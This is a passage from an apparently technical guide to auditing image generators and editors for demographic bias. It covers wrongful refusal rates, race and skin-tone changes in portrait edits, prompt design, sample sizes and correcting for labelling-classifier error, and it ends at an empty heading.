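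The team asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, both now old models, to show the faces of representative participants, first without and then with an instruction to diversify. A classifier labelled the faces. Without the instruction, DALL-E 3's images contained on average about 1.3 more racial groups than the historical record supported, compared with 2.0 to 2.2 more with it. Part of that excess may come from the classifier, because a single mislabelled face can add a group. The same classifier labelled both sets of images, though, so the increase between them is better evidence than the size of the excess in either set.

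One of the accuracy measures makes the results for race look much better than they are. It checks separately whether each of seven racial groups was correctly classed as dominant or not, then averages the results. If the participants were mostly White and the image shows mostly Black people, the other five groups still count as correct, and the image scores 71%. DALL-E 3 scored 77% without the instruction and 72% with it. The share of images with the right dominant group would be more informative. For gender, the paper gives identical figures for both models on all four measures under one of the instructions, probably because of a copying error.

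Asking DALL-E 3 for diversity lowered its accuracy on which races were present from 65% to 56–57%. Wan and colleagues avoided this loss by having a language model retrieve the relevant history and add it to the request, which raised accuracy to about 69%.

An auditor who finds such errors will want to know which part of the product caused them. According to Popular AI, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces automatically rewrites image prompts and returns the new wording in a separate field, which an auditor can save with each image. If the new wording adds an ancestry that contradicts the request, the rewriting caused the error. If the new wording is faithful to the request and the image is still wrong, the image model caused it.

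### Refusals of harmless requests

A safety filter that blocks a harmless request has made a false positive. The rate for each group is simple to define:

Wrongful refusal rate for group *g* = harmless requests naming *g* that the system refuses ÷ all harmless requests naming *g*

While testing something else, Dai and colleagues found large differences in how often image generators returned no image. Nano Banana 2, a Google model, returned none for 44.0% of their race prompts, 29.9% of their religion prompts and 19.0% of their profession prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for only 0.3% of all requests. The prompts that Nano Banana 2 refused on every attempt included "Brahmin people in a general social perception" and one about a bartender.

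These figures show that refusals can depend on the topic, but not that one group fares worse than another. The race category mixes many nationalities and ethnicities. Some prompts, such as "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", are hard to picture, and a system may return text because the prompt doesn't describe a clear scene. A fair comparison needs concrete scenes in which only the group changes, such as a Persian, a French and a Nigerian family at dinner. It should also include disability and illness. Smith and colleagues cite a request for a photo of "a person with bipolar disorder" that returned a content policy warning.

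Comparing raw refusal rates can mislead if the prompts about one group are more often harmful. Suppose a filter refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, whichever group they name. If 40% of the prompts about one group are harmful and 10% of those about another, the filter will refuse 37% of the first group's prompts and 11% of the second's, although it treats both groups identically. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models, found this effect in standard test sets. After adjustment for the mix of prompts, the gaps between groups were at most 1.16 percentage points for one model and 2.16 for another.

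The auditor should also test some requests that the system ought to refuse, because a product with no filter would have no wrongful refusals. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, pairs harmless prompts that are likely to trigger a refusal with unsafe versions of them, so a tester can measure both wrongful refusals and failures to refuse.

When a filter checks the finished image, a refusal can have two causes. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) ran 4,614 ordinary photo captions through Stable Diffusion, whose safety checker blocked 36 of the resulting images. Captions of pictures of women accounted for a notable share of these blocks. The generator may have produced more sexual images of women, or the checker may have misclassified acceptable images of women as sexual more often. The experiment could not separate these causes. If a model runs on the auditor's own computer,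 people can inspect the blocked images to determine the cause, but with a closed product the auditor can report only the combined effect.

Refusals also distort the other error rates. If a system refuses 30 of 100 requests for one group and gets 7 of the remaining 70 wrong, 10% of its images for that group are wrong, but 37% of the requests don't produce a correct image. The results should include both percentages.

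### Edited photographs

When a user uploads a portrait and asks for a change, the photograph shows who the result should look like. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Edit, three editors that anyone can download and run.

The study used 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection with labels for race, gender and age. The set has one portrait for every combination of seven races, two genders and six age bands. Ten prompts asked each editor to show the person in an occupation, such as chief executive, cleaner or fashion model. Ten more concerned vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair, ageing or receiving free meals. No prompt mentioned race, skin tone or gender, so any change in these was unrequested. Each editor produced 1,680 images.

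Two vision-language models, from Google and OpenAI, scored every result from 1 to 5 on several scales. The study counts a score of 3 or higher as a race change, where 3 means that some features changed ambiguously. It treats an edit as ignored if its success score is 2 or lower.

| Source portraits | FLUX.2-dev | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race change, all** | **13.4%** | **8.0%** | **9.2%** |
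| Black | 16.7% | 15.1% | 6.7% |
| East Asian | 9.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Indian | 18.5% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| Latino | 15.1% | 11.7% | 14.2% |
| Middle Eastern | 17.9% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.1% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| White | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| **Ignored edits, all** | **6.2%** | **21.6%** | **3.0%** |

White people kept their apparent race almost every time with all three editors, but the order of the other groups varied. Black portraits had the highest rate of changes with Step1X-Edit but one of the lower rates with Qwen-Edit, so one editor's ranking doesn't apply to another. Each group's percentage comes from about 240 edits of 12 people. The twenty edits of each face are not independent, and one unusual portrait could noticeably change a group's figure. The gap between White portraits and the rest is therefore much better supported than the ranking among the other groups.

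Step1X-Edit seems to preserve race best, but it also ignored more than a fifth of the requests, and an ignored request leaves race unchanged. If all the race changes occurred in completed edits, the rates among those edits were 14.3% for FLUX.2-dev, 10.2% for Step1X-Edit and 9.5% for Qwen-Edit, so Qwen-Edit preserved race best. Ignored requests and race changes trade off much as false matches and false non-matches do, and an auditor has to report them together.

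Skin became lighter in 62% to 71% of the images, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for White ones. The scoring method probably inflated the overall level. When the two scoring models differed by one point, the study averaged their scores and rounded halves up. On the skin-tone scale, where 3 means no change and 4 means slightly lighter, a 3 and a 4 became a 4, but a 2 and a 3 became a 3. A split between change and no change could therefore count as lightening but never as darkening. The study also gave the models each person's race, which may have influenced their scores.

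Seo and colleagues checked the models' scores by having 30 people recruited online rate 500 edited images, with three people rating each image. The raters saw less lightening. Their average skin-tone scores were 3.18 to 3.22, against 3.46 to 3.64 from the models, so the shift from "no change" was about a third as large. They still saw significant differences in skin-tone change between racial groups. They also rated the success of the edits 0.5 to 0.9 points lower than the models did, which suggests that the editors ignored more requests than the table shows. Average race-change scores were similar for people and models.

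The team then tried to remedy this by having a model describe the person's visible features and put the description before the request, for example "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". Edit success fell by 0.43 points on average. For FLUX.2-dev, the paper reports that race-change scores fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian and 0.06 for White.

Those reductions can't all be right. They average 0.87 points across the seven groups, which were about equal in size in the sample. But FLUX.2-dev's average score before the remedy was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62. The remedy may well help, but how much is unknown.

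Another experiment found that 84% to 86% of edits moved people toward an occupation's gender stereotype. Many of its prompts contain a pronoun that already fits the stereotype, such as a carpenter who is "he" or a nurse who is "she". An editor that only followed the pronoun would have produced the same result, so the experiment can't distinguish stereotyping from following the prompt.

### Testing whether the person is still the same

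The portrait-editing study checked whether a person's race seemed to change, but an edit can turn someone into a different person of the same race. Face recognition can test for this directly, and Seo and colleagues recommend adding such a measure.

Developers of personalised generators, which make new pictures of a person from a reference photograph, have begun to examine such errors. *PhotoVerse* (2023) compared generated faces with their references and reported that the similarity score varied by only about 0.03 between ethnic groups. This figure is hard to interpret without a match threshold, because a shift of 0.03 could matter a great deal if many scores lie near the threshold. *Photoswap* (2023), which replaces one person in a picture with another, noted that skin colours tended to blend when the two people looked very different.

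A fuller test would borrow its structure from biometrics:

1. Recruit equal numbers of people from each group, let them state their own group, and take at least two photographs of each.
2. Give the editor one photograph of each person, with requests that shouldn't alter the face, such as a new background or a suit.
3. For mated comparisons, compare the edited image with the person's other photograph. Comparing it with the uploaded one would favour an editor that copies most of the original.
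4. For non-mated comparisons, compare the edited image with photographs of other people of the same group, sex and age.
5. Make the same comparisons with the unedited photographs.

The auditor then subtracts the errors that the face matcher makes without any editing:

Identity loss for group *g* = FNMR*_g* with edited images − FNMR*_g* with unedited photographs

The non-mated comparisons, which pair images of different people, show whether the editor makes people look alike. If a group's edited portraits match images of other people more often than the original photographs did, the editor is making the faces of that group's members more similar.

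*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) shows why the unedited comparisons matter. Geradts created 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and used an image editor to place them in everyday scenes. At a threshold that falsely matched one in 1,000 pairs of different people, a commercial face recognition system failed to match 13.2% of the edited pictures to the person's passport-style portrait. The editor may have altered the faces, or the new poses and lighting may have caused the failures, and artificial people have no real second photograph that could show which explanation is right.

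The main difficulty is that the matcher scores demographic groups differently. Geradts tested six freely available matchers on real photographs and found that, at the same threshold, their false match rate was on average ten times as high for Indian faces as for White ones. If images of two different Indian people tend to get high scores, an editor could replace an Indian user with someone else and the result might still pass as a match. The audit would then overstate how well the editor preserves Indian users' identities. A matcher that gives low scores to a group's mated pairs would cause the opposite error.

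The remedy is to calibrate the matcher on real pairs from each group before looking at any edited images. The simplest way is to set a separate threshold for each group so that one in 1,000 non-mated pairs matches in every group. Separate thresholds would hide the matcher's flaws if the audit were testing the matcher, but here the matcher is only used to measure the editor, so correcting it doesn't hide the editor's flaws.

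Suppose that, after this step, the matcher rejects 2% of unedited mated pairs in one group and 5% in another, and that editing raises these rates to 10% and 13%. The editor added 8 percentage points to each group's rejection rate, and the remaining 3-point gap between the groups comes from the matcher.

Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, adjust the scores instead of the threshold. One method uses non-mated pairs alone. It subtracts the group's average non-mated score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. This lines up the scores of strangers across groups, but it can push the scores of mated pairs further apart. Another method fits a curve to both kinds of pair:

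adjusted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α*s* − β))

Here *s* is the original score, and the auditor estimates α and β separately for each group so that the adjusted scores are near 1 for mated pairs and near 0 for non-mated pairs. The second method suits an identity test better because the test depends on mated pairs. Linghu and colleagues found that most of their adjustments made five matchers fairer without reducing their accuracy.

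Calibration works only if the real pairs resemble those in the audit. In Geradts's results, the false match rate for Black faces was 0.72 times the average in one photo collection and 1.63 times the average in another. The threshold also depends on how the auditor picks the pairs. One matcher tested by Linghu and colleagues accepted 90% of mated pairs when they set the threshold on randomly chosen strangers of the same ethnicity and gender, but only 63% when they set it on a standard set that uses the most similar strangers. An auditor should therefore choose strangers by the same rule for calibration and for the test.

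The matcher should also differ from any that the generator uses internally. *InstantID* (2024), which presents a personalised generator built around a face recognition model, warns that the generator may inherit that model's biases. A test with the same model would tend to miss them, because it would compare faces in the same way as the generator. Even an independent matcher may accept a face whose skin has become lighter, since developers want it to recognise people under different lighting. The auditor therefore still has to measure skin tone separately.

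## Choosing prompts, sample sizes and group labels

Biometric tests and audits of edited photographs both start with pictures of real people. In an audit of neutral prompts, the system under test generates the pictures, so the auditor chooses the prompts, how many times to repeat each one, and a scheme for labelling the people who appear.

In an image-generator audit, the prompt list takes the place of the biometric test's subject pool. An auditor who prompts only for doctors, engineers and nurses can't say how the model draws parents, tourists or criminals, just as a laboratory that recruits nobody over 70 can't report error rates for that age group.

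### Occupations, surnames and places

Most audits ask for images of people in various occupations. Mucher, Pham and colleagues also asked for people with particular surnames and people from particular places in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026). They used 50 prompts of each kind and generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models. They chose these cues because American courts and agencies already accept them as indirect evidence of racial discrimination, for example when a lender refuses mortgages in certain neighbourhoods.

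| Prompt | What it tests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "A person who works as a lawyer" | Whether the model links jobs and status with certain groups | One job title can cover very different kinds of work |
| "A person with the last name Charles" | Whether the faces reflect the people who have that name | A name hints at ancestry, so the prompt is only partly neutral |
| "A person from Baltimore" | Whether the model shows a place's actual population | The result says nothing about roles or status |

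Different kinds of prompts expose different problems. For occupations, Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people compared with US census data. The largest gaps for Black people came from prompts with surnames or places that are more than 40% Black. Few American occupations have such a high share of Black workers, so an audit of occupations alone would probably have missed the worst results.

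Vague job titles are hard to match to the statistics an auditor compares with the images. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) points out that US figures divide "cleaner" into janitors (about 29% women) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). "Scientist" covers both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%). Asking for "a hotel housekeeper" or "a physicist" avoids the problem.

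A fixed list of prompts also misses skews that nobody thought to look for. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) looked beyond occupations and found, for example, that prompts for a person playing music usually produced men, while prompts mentioning pink, a child or reading produced women. *MineTheGap* (2025) also searches for biased prompts automatically. In its user study, people compared 15 images from a prompt it had found with 15 from a random prompt, and consistently judged the images from the found prompt more biased.

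If an auditor selects prompts for their skew, those prompts can't show how common skew is, and some of them get in by chance. Dai and colleagues checked their benchmark for such chance selections by generating new images for 300 prompts they had kept and 300 they had rejected. The new images leaned toward the stereotype for 61.2% of the kept prompts and 8.7% of the rejected ones. An auditor should therefore generate new images for any prompt found by searching, and report those results separately from the results for the main list.

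### Small changes of wording

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, gave Stable Diffusion four descriptions that mean nearly the same thing, each after the words "A photo with the face of". Paid workers labelled about 2,000 of the images by hand. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran a similar test on two commercial generators, with 400 images per wording and labels from software. These are the shares of images labelled as women:

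| Wording | Stable Diffusion | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | not tested | not tested |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | not tested | 72.5% | 99.5% |

GPT Image 1.5 almost never drew women when prompted with "a human being" but drew mostly women for "someone", so an auditor who tested only one wording would get a result that depended on that choice. Gemini drew mostly women whatever the wording, so auditors have to measure each model's sensitivity to wording separately. All three models drew more women for "a person" than for "an individual" or "a human being", though neither study tested why.

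Some synonyms make little difference. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) audited eight models with prompts that named an emotion and got similar results for "sad" and "unhappy".

Chance variation can also be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. Gupta and Brown tried five wordings for each of 20 occupations on four versions of Stable Diffusion, with 20 images per wording. The standard deviation of the male share across wordings averaged 9.6 percentage points in the oldest version and 13.3 in the newest. They interpret this as growing sensitivity to wording. But with 20 independent images and a true share of 50%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 11 points. The newest version's overall male share was the closest to 50%, where chance variation is largest, so at least part of the increase may be noise.

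An auditor can subtract the expected noise. For an observed standard deviation of 13 points around a 70% share, with 20 images per wording:

√(13² − 70 × 30 ÷ 20) = √(169 − 105) = 8 points

Language models can write alternative wordings, but someone has to check them. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used a language model to write ten "neutral" paraphrases for each occupation, and those for a fashion model included a close-up with "minimalist makeup". A simple check is to show each prompt to people who don't know the purpose of the audit and ask whether it suggests a particular group. The auditor should choose several wordings before generating any images, use the same ones for every item, and publish the result for each wording as well as the average.

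### ID photos or ordinary pictures

Mucher and colleagues added a style instruction to every prompt, asking for a photorealistic portrait of one person facing the camera, with a neutral expression and a clean background, like a standard ID photo. Such pictures are easier to label automatically because they show a single face from the front, and the plain background makes skin colour easier to measure.

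Asking for an ID photo makes the prompt less realistic, since few people who want a picture of a lawyer want a passport photograph. An ID photo also leaves out the clothes, setting and posture that show who is in charge and who is being helped, so it could not show the "white saviour" scenes that The Guardian reported. The 29 extra words in the prompt may also change who appears, since replacing "one person" with "a person" can raise the female share by 32 points.

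The auditor can measure that effect by running a random sample of the prompts with and without the style instruction and having people label both sets of images. If the group shares are close, ID photos can reasonably replace ordinary pictures for counting who appears. If the shares differ, the main result applies only to ID photos. Either way, the auditor needs ordinary pictures to study roles and stereotypes.

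The tool won't be able to label some ordinary pictures. Wei and colleagues discarded images in which their software found no face and generated replacements until they had 1,000 images with detected faces for each model and emotion. They discarded the most images for fear, because several models often drew people covering their faces with both hands. If a model draws women with covered faces more often than men, this procedure will undercount women. Counting the discarded images for each prompt and having people label a sample of them would reveal this.

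### Recording what the model received

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found that OpenAI's automatic rewriting of prompts often specified gender, race, ethnicity or age, and added words such as "traditional" and "diverse". This was partly deliberate, since Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* lists more diverse images as one aim of the rewriting in OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Customers of Microsoft's cloud service could not turn the rewriting off. Microsoft also warned that it varied from run to run, so an auditor who submitted the same prompt a hundred times could get images generated from a hundred different prompts.

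OpenAI's *Image generation* explains that the company still returns the revised text. Google's Imagen 4 also rewrites prompts by default. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, customers can turn this off, but the service returns the rewritten text only if the original has fewer than 30 words. Every prompt in the audit by Mucher and colleagues is longer than that when the ID-photo instruction is included. Unless they turned the rewriter off, their Imagen results come from rewritten prompts that they couldn't inspect.

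Where a service allows it, the auditor should run the prompts with rewriting on and off, and count how many rewritten prompts name a demographic group.

Models that an auditor downloads can contain hidden text too. Some interpret the prompt with a language model that is given a standing instruction, called a system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that these instructions can introduce demographic assumptions. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that group shares can also change with the guidance scale, a numerical setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image.

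The record for each image should include the original and rewritten prompts, the model version, the date, the settings and, where available, the seed (the number that determines the starting noise). Wei and colleagues say in one place that all their experiments used a fixed seed and in another that none did, so a reader can't tell how to repeat the experiments.

The model version should be dated, because a name such as "latest" can point to a different model next month. Providers shut down even dated versions. OpenAI scheduled GPT Image 1.5 for shutdown on 1 December 2026, less than a year after Balestri tested it. If the images are kept, other people can at least relabel them after a shutdown.

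### How many images

Suppose that 20 of 100 images from one prompt show women. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* independent images is:

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*] = 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.078

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the model's true share for this prompt is probably between 12% and 28%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 246 images. The formula doesn't work for a group that never appears, because it gives a margin of zero. If none of 100 images shows a group, its true share could still be as high as 3%.

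Auditors usually want to say something broader, such as how often a model draws women when asked for workers in general. They then pool images from many prompts, and the images are no longer independent. Pictures of construction workers resemble each other in gender more than they resemble pictures of nurses. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if every prompt gives the same share of women, and 1 if each prompt gives only women or only men. With *m* images per prompt, the variance of the pooled result grows by a factor called the design effect:

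design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For 50 prompts with 100 images each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 5,000 images carry as much information as 5,000 ÷ 30.7, or about 163, independent ones. For a share of 20%, the margin of error is 6.1 points, but treating all 5,000 images as independent would give 1.1.

Balestri's results for four prompt wordings on GPT Image 1.5 imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.4, so 0.3 is not extreme. At 0.4, his 1,600 images provide about as much evidence of how the model draws an unspecified person as 10 independent images would.

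The next table shows five designs, all with a ρ of 0.3 and a share of 20%. Mucher and colleagues list the first, second and fifth among earlier audits.

| Prompts × images per prompt | Total images | Equivalent independent images | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 300 | 2,400 | 26 | 15.2 points |
| 40 × 10,000 | 400,000 | 133 | 6.8 points |
| 50 × 100 | 5,000 | 163 | 6.1 points |
| 250 × 20 | 5,000 | 746 | 2.9 points |
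| 1,016 × 6 | 6,096 | 2,438 | 1.6 points |

Generating more images per prompt soon stops helping if the list of prompts is short. With 50 prompts and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 between images from the same prompt, even an unlimited number of images would be worth only 50 ÷ 0.3, or about 167, independent images. The same limit applies to tests of image quality. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a comparison of four models gave consistent conclusions only with more than 100 prompts.

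A long list with few images per prompt has the opposite weakness. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 47,040 prompts with eight images each, and found that its overall scores barely changed with only one image each. But eight images reveal little about a single prompt. If a model draws women 20% of the time, about one in six batches of eight images will contain no women. The list is also narrower than its length suggests. It covers 179 occupations, 12 pairs of opposite traits and 11 sets of social relations, and many prompts differ only in the demographic group they name.

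Whether the design effect applies depends on the claim. Gupta and Brown give a margin of about 1.8 points for each model's 2,000 images, which is reasonable for a claim about the exact prompts they used. If their 20 occupations stand for occupations in general, and images within each occupation have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the 2,000 images give only as much precision as about 65 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 10 points.

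The intervals in the audit by Mucher and colleagues seem too narrow for the same reason. They measured the distance between each prompt's racial shares and the census on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Flux Schnell averaged 0.310, with a reported interval of 0.309 to 0.320. But the distances had a standard deviation of 0.174, which gives a margin of error of about 0.028 over 150 prompts. That margin is too wide to separate Flux Schnell from Imagen, which averaged 0.312, but Stable Diffusion 3.5, at 0.452, is still clearly further from the census.

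Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by resampling whole sets of prompts instead of single images. To do this with 50 occupations, an auditor draws 50 at random from the list, allowing repeats, takes all the images for each, and recalculates the result. The auditor repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. All the wordings for one occupation should be resampled together. To compare two models, the auditor should give both the same prompts, subtract one model's share from the other's for each occupation, and resample those differences.

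Biometric testers count people as well as images because more photographs of the same people reveal little about anyone else. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 mated searches involving only 401 people, and its standard error implies that these gave about as much information as 1,500 independent searches. Similarly, generating more pictures of nurses reveals little about how a model draws judges.

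### Labelling people who don't exist

The laboratory's subjects stated their own ethnicity and gender. No real person sits behind a generated face to do the same, so an auditor can label only the group it appears to show. Wei and colleagues describe gender in their images as "visually encoded", and Wan and colleagues warn that their race and gender labels are not self-identified. The finding should therefore read "30% of the images appear to show women".

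A volunteer's own answer about their ethnicity overrides an observer's, but when two observers disagree about a generated face, there may be no fact that settles it. The labelling scheme should therefore include "unclear", and the auditor should report how often observers disagreed. Some groups can't be counted. Luo and colleagues, for example, use only male and female because they know of no reliable way to infer non-binary gender from appearance. An audit with that scheme can't determine whether a model leaves non-binary people out.

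Race categories differ between audits. A face that looks Indian belongs under "Asian" in the US census scheme that Mucher and colleagues follow, "South Asian" in BiasIG, and "Others" in the audit by Wei and colleagues. Wei and colleagues also put Latino and Middle Eastern faces under "Others", partly because 19 human raters often confused the three groups, although they identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time. Merging the groups makes the labels more reliable, but the audit then can't detect a model that draws Middle Eastern people and never Indian ones. Luo and colleagues leave out Hispanic people because the term covers people of many appearances and a label would depend on stereotypes.

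Labeling by skin tone instead of race avoids some of these arguments, but it measures something different. Skin tone can vary widely within a race, and people of different races can have the same skin tone.

The Fitzpatrick scale, which *Gender Shades* used, describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, a property generated faces don't have. It also distinguishes light tones more finely than dark ones. The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten tones and covers dark skin better, but its neighbouring tones are close together. Mucher and colleagues found them hard to tell apart when sampling colours, and Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera or background shifted a person's apparent tone by more than one step.

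Software can instead measure colour directly in CIELAB, a system that describes any visible colour with three numbers. *L\** is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), *a\** runs from green to red, and *b\** from blue to yellow. Two further values follow from these:

hue angle = arctan(*b\** ÷ *a\**)

chroma (strength of colour) = √(*a\**² + *b\**²)

Skin with an *a\** of 12 and a *b\** of 16 has a hue angle of about 53°, between red (0°) and yellow (90°), and a chroma of 20. These continuous values can capture differences that a ten-step scale would miss, such as that between reddish and yellowish skin of equal lightness.

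CIELAB describes the colour of pixels, though, which depends on lighting and make-up as well as skin. Balestri tried to correct for lighting by treating the brightest pixels in the background as white, which could distort the result if those pixels show a yellow lamp. The software excluded eyes, lips and eyebrows but still measured blusher on the cheeks. The generators often gave women blusher, so make-up may explain some of the measured difference in skin tone between women and men. An auditor who reports CIELAB values should also have people rate a sample of the faces on the Monk scale, since viewers can partly allow for lighting and make-up.

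An auditor can test a labelling tool on photographs of real people, such as those in Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), and count its mistakes for each group. FHIBE, released in 2025, contains pictures of nearly 2,000 people who consented to their use and stated their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Many older collections, by contrast, use photographs taken from the internet without consent.

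FHIBE can't supply the correct label for a generated face, and a tool's error rates on photographs may not hold for generated images. FHIBE's participants are not a random sample of any population, so their group shares aren't a suitable target for a generator. FHIBE also records how people describe themselves, while an audit of generated faces requires labels for how the faces appear to others. If a tool labels someone who reports mixed ancestry as White, the label conflicts with that person's self-description but may match the one most strangers would choose. To calibrate a tool for apparent group, the auditor would also need several observers to label the same photographs.

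## Correcting for the labelling tool's mistakes

Once observers have labelled a set of faces, the auditor can count how often the tool disagrees with them. Biometric practice applies more directly here than to any other part of an audit of neutral prompts, because labelling a man as a woman is an error, while drawing a man for "a photo of a doctor" is not. The tool therefore has an error rate for each group, and its errors distort the audit's count.

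### From the true share to the observed share

Let *p* be the share of women among the generated faces, as observers would label them. Let α₀ be the share of women whom the tool labels as women, and α₁ the share of men whom it labels as men. The tool's count of women includes the women it labels correctly and the men it labels wrongly:

observed share = *p* × α₀ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − α₁)

The IBM classifier tested in *Gender Shades* made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Suppose an auditor used it to label images from a generator that draws equal numbers of women and men at every skin tone. At the error rates from that study, the audit would find about 39% women among darker-skinned people and 47% among lighter-skinned people. The generator would seem to be drawing too few darker-skinned women, although the classifier's errors caused the whole difference.

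Rearranging the equation gives the correction:

*p* = [observed share − (1 − α₁)] ÷ (α₀ + α₁ − 1)

The observed share would be 1 − α₁ for a generator that drew only men and α₀ for one that drew only women. The correction measures how far the audit's result is from the first value, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In their terms, α₀ is the test's sensitivity and α₁ is its specificity.

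### A trial on hand-labelled faces

Teo and colleagues introduced the correction to image generators in 2023 as CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. To get trustworthy labels for testing it, they paid workers to label the Stable Diffusion images and about 9,000 faces from each of two older generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, which produce faces without a prompt. They then drew 30 batches of 400 images, ran a classifier on each batch and averaged the observed shares.

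By the workers' labels, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces were women. The most accurate of four classifiers trained for the task labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men correctly, or about 97% on average. Even so, it put the share of women at 61.0%. The correction gives:

(0.610 − 0.017) ÷ (0.947 + 0.983 − 1) = 0.593 ÷ 0.930 = 0.638

The error fell from 4.98% to 0.62% of the true share, or from 3.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

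The uncorrected 95% interval, from 60.2% to 61.8%, missed the true share. Generating more images would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The corrected interval, from 62.9% to 64.6%, contained the true share. With a weaker classifier, which correctly labelled 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, the uncorrected share of women was 53.2%, so the generator would have looked nearly balanced. The correction raised that figure to 63.6%.

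The same tool can overstate a group's share in one audit and understate it in another. With the 97% classifier, the two kinds of mistake cancel when women make up about 24% of the faces. The classifier undercounts women when their share is higher than that and overcounts them when it is lower. An auditor therefore can't correct every result by adding the same number of points.

For the Stable Diffusion images, Teo and colleagues used CLIP, a general model that matches images with text. It mislabelled 2.5% of men and 0.2% of women. For the prompt ending in "an individual", CLIP labelled 20.3% of the faces as women, compared with the workers' 18.6%, and the correction reduced CLIP's figure to 18.7%. For "a person", 54.8% of the faces were women, so there were fewer men to mislabel, and CLIP's figure of 55.6% was closer to the actual share.

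Teo and colleagues also question earlier claims that generators had become fairer, because some papers reported relative improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, well below the 4.98% error of the best classifier here. This comparison weakens those claims less than it seems to, because a tool that errs at the same rates on two generators shrinks the difference between them (by 7% in this case) but doesn't reverse it. The tool can still misrank generators by how balanced they are. With the 97% classifier, a generator that draws 50% women appears to draw 48.2%, and one that draws 53% appears to draw 51.0%, so the second looks more balanced than the first.

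CLEAM's interval also treats the classifier's error rates as exact, although they come from a limited number of validation faces. An approximate variance that includes this uncertainty is:

variance of *p* ≈ [*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n* + *p*²α₀(1 − α₀) ÷ *n*₀ + (1 − *p*)²α₁(1 − α₁) ÷ *n*₁] ÷ (α₀ + α₁ − 1)²

Here *q* is the observed share, *n* the number of independent images in the audit, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ the numbers of women and men in the validation set. For the StyleGAN2 example with 1,000 independent images and 100 validation faces of each gender, the margin of error is 4.5 points. Treating the error rates as exact would reduce it to 3.3 points.

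### Small groups

Small groups need the correction most, but it is also least reliable for them. Suppose that 2% of a generator's faces belong to some group. The tool recognises 95% of them and wrongly assigns 3% of everyone else to the group:

observed share = 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.048

The audit would report the group's share as 4.8%, more than twice the true figure, and about six in ten of the faces labelled as belonging to the group would be mislabelled. It would still report 3% for a generator that never drew the group.

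The correction recovers the 2% only if the auditor knows the false positive rate accurately. Entering 4% instead of 3% gives a corrected share of 0.9%, and entering 2% gives 3.1%. If the auditor measured the rate on 300 faces from outside the group, its margin of error would be 1.9 points. That alone would give the corrected share a margin of about 2 points, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the generator drew the group at all. Reducing this margin to half a point would take about 5,000 such faces.

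The formula returns a negative share whenever the observed share is below the assumed false positive rate. This could be due to chance or a wrong error rate. The auditor should report zero, with an interval, and check whether the error rates apply to the images being audited.

There is a cheaper method if people can label some of the audit's own images. They check a random sample of the images that received the group's label and another sample of those that didn't. The auditor then calculates:

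*p* = observed share × share of the group's labels that are right + (1 − observed share) × share of the other labels that are wrong

In the example, 39.3% of the images labelled as the group belong to it, as do 0.1% of the other images, which again gives an estimate of 2%. This calculation doesn't divide by a small number. In an audit of 5,000 images, checking 200 with the group's label and 1,000 without it would reduce the margin of error from the tool's mistakes to about 0.4 percentage points. The 39.3% and 0.1% depend on how common the group is in the generator's images, so the auditor can't reuse them for another generator.

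### Three or more groups

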